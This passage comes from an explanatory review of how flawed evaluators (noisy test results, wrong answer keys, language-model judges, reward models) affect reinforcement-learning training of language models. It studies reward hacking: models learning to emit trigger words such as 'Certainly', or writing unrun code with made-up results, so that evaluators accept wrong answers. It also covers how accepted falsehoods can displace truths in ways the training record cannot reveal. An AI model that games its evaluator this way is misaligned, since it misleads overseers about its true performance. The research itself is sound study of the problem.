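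A 2-point loss is small for a noise level that should require about six times as many samples, probably because the clean runs had more samples than they needed. Under the published settings, each exercise came up about 33 times during training, with 16 new programs and a new draw of flips each time, so the errors had many chances to average out. Rad and colleagues went through their problems only twice, and at J = 0.7 their model had made about 73% of its clean gain. Qwen3 8B made about 99% of its clean gain at the same J, which corresponds to 15% flips. The tasks and noise patterns also differ, so repetition may explain only part of the difference in results.

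### Why flipping a whole group does so little damage

A flip turns a reward r into 1 − r. If it flips the whole group, the group's average a becomes 1 − a, so each reward's difference from the average changes sign but keeps its size, and the standard deviation stays the same. In a group of eight with three acceptances, the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 become −1.29 and +0.77.

Write A for the list of advantages that correct verdicts would give. Training uses A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, so the expected signal is:

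(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

When 20% of the evaluator's judgments are flipped at random, the average training signal points in the same direction as it would without errors, but is 60% as strong. The formula doesn't account for GRPO limiting the size of the update or the optimiser rescaling it, so the weights may not move exactly 60% as far.

Real evaluators are unlikely to reverse all their verdicts on a group at once. A human rater's mistakes would look more like separate flips, which lowered scores more. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.884 for clean training at the same step. It finished at 0.863 when programs were flipped separately and at 0.852 when test results were. GLM4 9B, another open model, scored 0.884 with clean training, 0.895 with whole-group flips, 0.835 with separate program flips and 0.864 with separate test-result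 flips. Separate flips at 10% lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, more than whole-group flips did at 20%, although each figure comes from only one or two runs.

All four patterns give the same expected reward, but they affect training differently because GRPO normalises each group after the flips. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. If the evaluator judges them all correctly, or flips the whole group, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. If it wrongly rejects one, that program gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about +0.38 each. Over many repetitions the effects of such errors cancel out, but until then they add noise. This noise is likely to grow as the policy improves, since more groups then consist entirely of correct programs.

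The policy may also look more tolerant of flipped rewards than it is, because the researchers never flipped the −0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, so some of its climb from 0.487 to 0.890 may come from learning to present a program at all. Even at 50% flips, the average run peaked at 0.599, above the starting score, before ending at 0.355 with very large differences between runs.

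Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their method can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. For each group of programs, they chose at random whether to fail all the passing results and, separately, whether to pass all the failing ones. If only one of these happens, every program gets the same reward, so the group provides no signal about correctness. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the distribution of the signal. In a smaller set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, with one run per noise level, peak scores didn't decline steadily as noise rose, but even without noise the model's scores fell well below their peaks by the end of training.

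### Model judges and science questions

In two further runs, a language model judge predicted whether each test would pass, replacing the tests themselves. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge assigned kept rising.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results they saw, so a high TPR was not enough. The programs the smaller judge accepted were correct less often, but each judge saw only programs from the policy it was training, and a worse policy produces more wrong programs to accept. With one run per judge, the experiment can't separate the effect of a judge's error rates from that of the kinds of errors it made. A judge's errors also depend on what the program looks like, so the theory of random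 flips does not cover these runs.

Plesner and colleagues ran one small test outside programming, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 questions, using a method related to GRPO, and tested it on 198 others. The model's best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct verdicts, 0.604 with 5% whole-group flips and 0.603 with 30%. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to training on factual claims. But each figure is the peak of a single run, and the gain from training on correct verdicts is only about 12 questions, so a 2-point loss like the one on MBPP would be too small to detect.

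### Models that improve on random rewards

A model that improves under a noisy evaluator may not have learned much from the verdicts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random, which is equivalent to using an evaluator with J = 0. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

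This seems to contradict the equation from Rad and colleagues, which predicts no systematic change at J = 0. But the equation assumes updates too small for clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update, to matter. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Suppose clipping stops an update from raising the probability of a piece of text by more than 20%. A piece with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a piece with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates can then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

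One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math is to reason by writing code without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised its frequency from 65% to over 90%. Such rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had already seen test problems in its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards can activate memorised answers. None of these explanations requires the rewards to carry information about which answers were right.

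The model's starting score may also have been misleadingly low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, a meaningless prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the gains in such studies should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

A study of noise tolerance therefore needs a control run with random rewards. Otherwise, a model that keeps most of its gain at 30% noise might have kept most of it at 50% too. Rad and colleagues included such a control, and it gained only 0.6 points out of a possible 8.0, so their evaluator's verdicts drove the learning. The 50% runs by Plesner and colleagues serve the same purpose, except that the format penalty wasn't flipped. A tolerance result from Qwen2.5-Math alone, without a control, is very weak evidence. The same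 control would be useful in training on factual claims, because a model may already have learned an answer that it doesn't usually give.

### Wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked those labels, discarded the ones that appeared right, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. This model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

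The wrong labels were easy for the model to match because they came from its own earlier mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher than when it trained on correct labels. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Training with random whole numbers as labels pushed the model well below its starting level. The random rewards that produced gains were a different treatment, a coin flip that accepts half of all answers, right or wrong. A random number almost never matches a correct answer, so the few answers it accepts are almost all wrong. GRPO reinforces a lone accepted answer very strongly, which probably explains some of the decline.

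Zhu and Kang conclude that noisy data is destructive and that there is no safe level of it. Their results undermine the claim that a model can learn just as well from wrong labels, but they don't refute the theory of random error, because the errors in these experiments come from wrong answer keys and are therefore persistent. At low error rates, the losses they found may also be similar in size to those that Plesner and colleagues describe as tolerable. With 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 1.5 points, which is within the interval that Plesner and colleagues give for 10% whole-group flips.

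When half the labels were wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, including one that corrects the rewards using the true error rates, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

Zhu and Kang's best argument is that randomly flipped rewards are unrealistic. They cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who found that a model still improved with up to 40% of its rewards flipped at random, and object that rule-based checkers return the same verdict on the same answer each time. To measure the effect of real human mistakes, they took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected these by hand and trained five large models on both versions. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Going through the original examples more often would not have averaged out the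 mistakes, because they were the same on every pass.

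## What happens when the evaluator makes the same mistakes every time?

Sampling the same answer repeatedly helps training distinguish true answers from false ones only when the evaluator's verdict on that answer varies. Suppose an evaluator accepts every true answer and 20% of false ones, and the model is asked when the Berlin Wall fell. If the evaluator's errors are random, answering "1991" 100 times earns about 20 rewards, while answering "1989" 100 times earns 100. If its errors are persistent, it accepts the same 20% of false answers every time. If "1991" is one of them, that answer also earns 100 rewards, and taking more samples won't distinguish it from "1989".

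The evaluator has the same TPR, FPR and J in both cases, so a developer can't use these numbers to tell which kind of error it is making. In GRPO, a true answer and an accepted falsehood in the same group get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the true one. A wrong answer key, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments, does more damage than accepting both answers, because the evaluator accepts the falsehood and rejects the truth, which makes J −1 on that question.

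### What a high J can hide

Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of true outputs. Among false outputs, 3% repeat a popular misconception, and the evaluator accepts all of these. It accepts 2% of the other false outputs. Its overall FPR is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.05, and its J is 0.90. But on questions where the policy's only false answer is the misconception, its J is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. Training on those questions pushes the policy slightly towards the misconception. A developer who looked only at the overall J would conclude that the evaluator was excellent.

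An audit that reports a single error rate would also miss this problem, so the auditor has to sort the errors by kind. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers by category, argues that predicting the effect of systematic errors requires knowing their pattern as well as how often they occur. It uses a test that needs no human judge. The auditor rewrites a correct answer without changing its value, and any checker that rejects the new version has made a mistake. The auditor can also test for false positives by changing the answer's meaning and checking whether it is still accepted. This could work for dates and names, but it would be harder for prose, where it can be unclear whether a small change of wording affects the truth of a claim.

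### From 60% true to 92%, or back to 60%

Suppose 60% of a policy's outputs are true, 5% are false but the evaluator always accepts them, and 35% are false and it always rejects them. The evaluator accepts every true output and 5 of every 40 false ones, so its J is 0.875.

If training only removes the rejected outputs, the policy ends up with 60/65 = 92.3% true outputs and 7.7% false ones. Filtering has this effect if the policy learns to reproduce the accepted outputs in exactly the proportions found in the training data. The gain is large, but further training on the same verdicts does not push the false share below 7.7%, because every output now earns the full reward.

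Training may also change the balance between truths and accepted falsehoods, which starts at 12 to 1. Let k be the factor by which training multiplies the odds of an accepted falsehood against a truth. Once the rejected outputs are gone:

share of true outputs = 60 / (60 + 5k)

| k | True outputs | False outputs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 1 |
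| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 1 |
| 4 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 1 |
| 8 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1 |
| 16 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 1 |

At k = 8, the policy is exactly as truthful as it was before training, although its average reward has risen from 0.65 to 1. The policy is arguably worse off, because the evaluator could have caught 35 of the 40 falsehoods in every 100 outputs before training and now catches none. The evaluator has not changed, but its J on the policy's outputs has fallen from 0.875 to zero.

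### What decides whether accepted falsehoods gain on the truth

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for training with an evaluator that makes the same mistakes every time. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against an automatic checker. The paper calls any falsehood the evaluator accepts a "hack", even if nothing resembling cheating produced it.

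For each group of outputs there is a direction in which to change the model's weights so that the logarithm of the group's probability rises fastest. Write s_T for this direction for true outputs, s_F for accepted falsehoods and s_R for rejected outputs. Let q be the share of falsehoods among accepted outputs. Then q grows exactly when:

(s_F − s_T) · (s_T − s_R) + q · |s_F − s_T|² > 0

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other.

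Moya and colleagues call the product of the two differences correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour truths over rejected outputs also favour accepted falsehoods over truths. In a history course, for example, the rejected answers might be vague, the true ones fairly specific, and the accepted falsehoods full of invented detail. A policy that learns to be more specific will then produce more truths, but its share of accepted falsehoods will grow even faster. Leakage can also be negative, as when the true answers are the most specific.

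The remaining term, q · |s_F − s_T|², is the hack bias. Accepted falsehoods earn rewards too, so part of each update pushes directly towards them, in proportion to their share. The hack bias is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger q means a stronger push, as long as the directions stay the same. When q is small, as in the 60/5/35 example, the leakage usually matters more.

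In the simplest policy that Moya and colleagues analyse, there are only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and each has its own adjustable number. If p is the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts, and p_T and p_F are the shares that are true and falsely accepted, the logarithm of the odds of falsehood against truth changes at the rate

(1 − p) · (p_F − p_T)

For the 60/5/35 policy this is 0.35 × (0.05 − 0.60), or about −0.19, so true outputs become more common relative to the false ones the evaluator accepts. If we follow the equations until the evaluator accepts 99% of outputs, only about 1% of the accepted outputs are false, which is below the 7.7% floor.

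That good result depends on the truth being a single output. Suppose instead that the policy words the truth in 20 different ways, each 3% of the total, and always words the falsehood the same way. If every wording has its own adjustable number, the rate becomes 0.35 × (0.05 − 0.03), which is positive, so the falsehood starts to gain even though truths outnumber it 12 to 1. Neither calculation describes a real language model, which uses the same weights for all its outputs, but they show that the starting proportions alone don't determine whether the falsehood gains.

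A growing share of accepted falsehoods does not always make the policy less truthful overall. At k = 4 the share has risen from 7.7% to 25%, but 75% of outputs are now true, up from 60%. According to Moya and colleagues, truthfulness falls while the reward rises when

p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p)

The left side is the truth lost as accepted outputs shift towards falsehood, and the right side is the truth gained as the evaluator accepts more outputs. The gain shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%, so a training run can improve for a while and then get worse.

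In small simulated decision problems, training raised both reward and correctness when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 50% were wrong, correctness fell throughout the run.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. The researchers first prepared the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model began with equal shares of accepted errors and correct answers, as in the mixture, training multiplied the odds of an accepted error over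 a correct answer by about 44. The error was unusually easy to find because the model only had to copy the hint, so the experiment shows that accepted errors can replace correct answers but not how often this would happen.

### What nobody can learn from the verdicts

The developers of the 60/5/35 policy see the evaluator accept 65 of every 100 outputs at first and all 100 later. Moya and colleagues prove that the developers cannot determine from the training record alone whether some of the accepted outputs are false. This holds even when the record includes every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients.

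The proof compares a world where everything the evaluator accepts is true with one where some of it is false. The evaluator gives the same verdicts in both, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. An alarm that uses only this record will therefore go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate will equal its false alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted outputs are false doesn't help to find them. In a third world, the 60% are the accepted falsehoods and the 5% are the truths, but the record is still the same. Any method that uses the record to label an accepted output "true" or "false" must therefore be wrong about that output at least half the time in one of these worlds.

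The same swap shows that no remedy is guaranteed to work. If an adjustment to training makes accepted falsehoods rarer without making truths rarer in one world, it makes truths rarer in the other, and the developers can't tell from the record which world they are in. Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference model doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty limits how far the share of accepted falsehoods can move from its level in the reference model, but not whether it rises or falls.

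These results rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of true and false to the accepted outputs. Someone who reads the outputs and knows some history can exclude most of those assignments, but only by using knowledge that the verdicts don't contain. Moya and colleagues also use audits of accepted outputs to correct the training, and this worked in their digit task.

The growth condition needs stronger assumptions than the impossibility results. Moya and colleagues assume that the evaluator stays fixed and never rejects a true output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. If the evaluator rejects some truths, the condition still describes the balance among accepted outputs, but overall truthfulness can also fall because the model loses the rejected truths. Real training uses samples, finite steps and limits on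 each update, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under this rescaling the largest gap in the field. The three directions also change during training, so meeting the condition at one moment doesn't imply growth later.

### Training on tests with natural gaps

The researchers planted the error in the digit task, but Zhang measured the effect of errors already present in a widely used set of tests. These tests come from MBPP, which Plesner and colleagues also used and which has about three tests for each Python exercise. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests, keeping everything else the same.

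The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang trained it with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps, five times under each reward. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The test set had 292 other exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection, all scored with added tests. Before collecting the data, Zhang declared that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would not count as important harm.

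The Qwen model trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind the one trained on the added tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. But both models gained little from training, between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the MBPP exercises and about 1.6 on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of the total gain. The damage was small in absolute terms, but the experiment can't rule out that the errors prevented a fair part of the improvement that training could have produced.

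The errors had a much larger effect on the reward. On the training exercises, the reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the added tests, with no matching improvement on new exercises.

Zhang then checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and found that 47.6% were actually wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the other cases the added tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the exercise didn't allow. Zhang's first estimate of the share of wrong programs was 68.8%, and it fell as Zhang added rules for excusing programs that weren't really wrong. The final share was 45.4% for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for the Llama model, where the audit was less thorough.

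In the terms of the 60/5/35 example, k stayed close to 1. Programs that failed the added tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones in the first quarter of the Qwen training and 15.2% in the last. If about half of those programs were truly wrong, roughly 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs throughout. Zhang also trained the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is good evidence for the DeepSeek model but weak evidence for the Llama model, because the Llama test would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

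The models didn't seem to be learning to fool the tests. Fresh samples from the untrained models contained the same kinds of wrong output, and on the exercise with the most persistent problem, no two of the 55 wrong programs were the same. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made and did not introduce new ones. The models still had an opportunity to learn to fool the tests, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the added tests. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to programs that were at least suspect.

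Zhang could predict before training began which exercises would produce these errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Ranking the exercises by this figure closely matched ranking them by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173, so the overall average of about 15% was not representative of either group. The check was least reliable on hard exercises, where too few of the untrained model's programs passed the original tests to reveal gaps in those tests.

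The results are too inconsistent to show whether the damage extended to new exercises with weak original tests. On the 47 held-out exercises of this kind, the Qwen model trained on original tests ended 1.6 points behind, but five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference. The DeepSeek model had a difference of about the same size in the opposite direction. Zhang treats this analysis as exploratory.

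### Errors that ruin the policy

Egashira and colleagues got much worse outcomes from errors they introduced deliberately. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of long decimal numbers. Because these sums can be checked exactly, they could add one error rule at a time and still measure the true success rate. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table shows the percentages after 500 training steps.

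| Error in the evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |

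Accepting half the wrong answers at random lowered the policy's score by a few points, while a rule about one word destroyed the policy. The general pattern held over three repetitions and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used them. The models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. They stopped improving once nearly every output contained it, because the evaluator then accepted everything, which made every advantage zero. The models rewarded for "python" wrote a program that nobody ran and followed it with a made-up result. The rule rewarded this habit at the expense of working through the sum.

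Egashira and colleagues measured the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect evaluator would give to outputs containing the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than others. To test whether conditional advantage predicts the outcome, they trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word phrases. Four of these phrases illustrate the pattern.

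| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers ruined the policy. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A phrase associated with right answers led to a plateau, even if fairly rare at first, because the policy picked it up while learning to do the sums. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers did almost no harm, probably because the policy learned other ways to get sums right before the phrase could spread.

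The error rate at the start of training does not predict any of this. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues limited the rule that accepts approximate answers to those that were too high, or to those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers the evaluator accepted, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably pulls the policy in that direction, while accepting them on both sides leaves it centred on the right answer.

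Persistent rejection of right answers did much less damage, as the last row of the first table suggests. The policy can often avoid rejection by giving the same answer in another form. When the evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But if the evaluator rejects everything true on some topic, rewording doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing useful about that topic.

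### Why the results differ

Zhang studied persistent errors in evaluators with a positive J, as did Egashira and colleagues. They also trained for a similar number of steps, and in the arithmetic runs the models were exploiting the approximate-answer rule almost all the time after about 50 steps. The length of training is therefore unlikely to explain why their results differed.

A better explanation is that the planted rules work on every question. A policy that learns to write "python" is rewarded on every sum, and each reward strengthens the habit on all of them. The gaps in MBPP's tests, by contrast, are specific to individual exercises. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one exercise's tests, but repeating that mistake in other programs earns nothing. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often an evaluator errs than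 on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

Egashira and colleagues' milder results fit this explanation. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect evaluator. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never discovered the rule. Rewarding outputs of a particular length mostly slowed training, because the models had trouble hitting that length. Chance can also matter, as in an experiment with a language-model judge, cited by Gupta and Joshi, where five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

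The training also changed the models by different amounts. Clean training took the arithmetic models from about 20% to about 90%, while Zhang's models gained two or three points. Training that barely improves correct behaviour may also be too weak to spread an error, so Zhang's result could partly reflect weak training rather than harmless errors. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks, and Rajan's results are a reason for caution about them, because the stronger attacker got wrong patches past the same tests on far more tasks than the weaker one did. A more capable model may be able to deliberately exploit a gap in the evaluator that a 1.5-billion-parameter model cannot.

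All of these experiments used code, arithmetic or digit sequences, so applying them to factual claims takes some guesswork. A wrong date in an answer key looks like one of Zhang's gaps, since it rewards one false answer to one question. An evaluator that accepts any claim with a citation is closer to the "Certainly" rule. If answers with citations are also more often true, the policy would probably learn to cite something every time and then stop getting more accurate. An evaluator that accepts a style in which the policy is usually wrong, such as exact figures for events that few people wrote about, would correspond to the "python" case.

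## Does a more accurate evaluator train a better model?

Egashira and colleagues designed their error rules for the experiment. Developers more often choose between ready-made judges, each with its own mix of errors, and the obvious choice is the one that scores highest on an accuracy test. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether that judge also trains the best model. Unlike the earlier experiments Plesner led, which used flipped test results, this study used the judges' own errors.

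### Twelve judges and the models they trained

The researchers screened 52 language models as judges and picked 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were health questions from HealthBench and, for the largest model only, legal and financial questions from PRBench. These questions have no single right answer. Each comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as mentioning a dangerous side effect. The judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward for GRPO.

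Three large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained models on other questions. They also supplied the reference verdicts for measuring the judges' agreement, mainly with a statistic called F1. Suppose a reference model marks 40 of 100 criteria as met, a judge marks 44, and they have 32 of these in common. Then:

F1 = 2 × 32 / (40 + 44) = 0.76

F1 is 1 for perfect agreement. It doesn't count the criteria that both mark as unmet, so it can make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is. In this example, a judge that marked all 100 criteria as met would still get 0.57.

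The table shows some of the results on the harder health questions, averaged over the three reference models.

| Judge used in training | F1 | 8B model | 4B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
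| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but Gemma trained some of the best models, while Qwen left all three models worse than before training. Youden's index (J) would not have separated them either, since the published figures imply a J of about 0.58 for Gemma and 0.55 for Qwen. Plesner and colleagues could not explain Qwen's failure. Qwen returned no verdict on 8% of criteria during screening, the highest rate among the twelve evaluators, which may have contributed.

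Judges with higher agreement sometimes trained worse models. On a mixture of harder and easier health questions, GPT-oss 20B had an F1 of 0.81, and the 8B model trained with it scored 0.37. Grok 4.20 had a lower F1 of 0.71, but the model trained with it scored 0.46. The untrained model scored 0.33. Grok's agreement figures are identical for the two sets of questions, which suggests that they were not measured separately, but the two judges rank in the same order on the harder questions alone.

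LFM2 24B was a very weak judge. Its F1 of 0.54 is no better than marking everything as met, and its J works out to roughly 0.08. The 8B model still improved a little when trained with this judge, but the two smaller models got worse, and the smallest ended up giving answers about one token long (a token is a word or piece of a word).

Accuracy was still a fair guide to how well a judge would train a model among the judges that worked, although it didn't identify the Qwen3 8B judge as one that would fail. Apart from that judge and LFM2, the ten judges had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.83, and their 8B models scored between 0.27 and 0.34. Higher agreement went with slightly higher scores. When Plesner and colleagues left out only the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge, and F1 for about 47%. In a separate analysis that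 included this judge but only the 8B models, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about a tenth of the variation in scores.

The small differences in the table mean little because the researchers ran no controlled repeats. They also didn't train a model with any of the three reference judges, which would have cost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $133 per thousand health tasks, compared with $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap judge can match more expensive ones in this group, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from using a nearly perfect judge.

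An evaluator can also agree with a reference model and still be wrong. The three reference models all agreed on only 81.5% of the criteria in a sample. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but a judge that errs 5% of the time would make no errors in 50 verdicts about one time in thirteen. Many criteria concern whether an answer is complete or useful, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer falsehoods.

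Some of the improvement may not have required an accurate judge. On the financial questions, LFM2 had an F1 of 0.41, yet the model trained with it gained about half as much as the best one. Under every judge, answers to the legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the maximum of 5,000. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so even a poor judge might reward length. A control run with random rewards would have helped show how much of the gain depended on the verdicts.

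### Accuracy across questions and within one question

An evaluator can be accurate overall and still provide no training signal. Suppose a policy gives true answers 90% of the time on half of its training questions and 10% of the time on the other half. An evaluator that accepts every answer to the easy questions and rejects every answer to the hard ones is right 90% of the time. Its TPR is 0.90, its FPR is 0.10, and its J is 0.80. But it gives every answer to the same question the same verdict, so every advantage in GRPO is zero.

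Real judges are less extreme, but some of their accuracy probably comes from recognising which questions the policy tends to get wrong. That part of their accuracy doesn't help training. Conversely, an error that raises the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount lowers the evaluator's accuracy but has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the average score for that question. To predict the effect on training, a developer should therefore measure how well the evaluator separates true from false answers to the same question.

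F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria much more weight. One judge can therefore make its mistakes on the criteria that decide which answer wins, while another makes the same number on criteria that matter less.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

An evaluator that gives a score instead of a yes or no can rank answers perfectly and still train a model poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. A reward model that gives every true answer 0.51 and every false one 0.49 has perfect accuracy by this definition, but each update is tiny if the training method uses the raw difference in scores.

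The relevant quantity is the reward variance, meaning how much the scores vary among the answers that the policy is likely to give to a question. Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit rises by a factor of 10. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The fast one gives a high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

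To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a large reward model as the source of truth. They made one evaluator by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.11. Another reward model, trained on the policy's own answers, ranked 66% of pairs of those answers correctly and had a variance of 0.63. The policy improved faster with this less accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model also worked better than the true scores, whose variance was 0.26.

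This advantage didn't last. With longer training under imperfect reward models, the true score levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues therefore don't recommend ignoring accuracy. After one pass, accuracy and variance together predicted the true gain better than either did alone, although the comparison included only a few reward models.

The experiment is less directly relevant to GRPO, because the main runs used a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so squeezing all the scores together leaves its advantages unchanged. But if the scores of 0.51 and 0.49 also fluctuate randomly by 0.05, GRPO enlarges the fluctuations along with the signal. With verdicts of 1 and 0, variance is low only when the evaluator accepts nearly all or nearly none of the answers.

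Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate good answers from bad ones but give similar scores to all the answers that a particular policy produces. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that which reward model worked best depended on the language model being trained. Developers therefore can't choose an evaluator from a leaderboard alone.

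### When the outputs move away from the test set

Accuracy on other models' answers can be especially misleading. In the same experiments, a reward model trained only on such answers ranked 76% of pairs of them correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Reward models with this gap trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the evaluator's score rises while the quality it should measure stays the same or falls.

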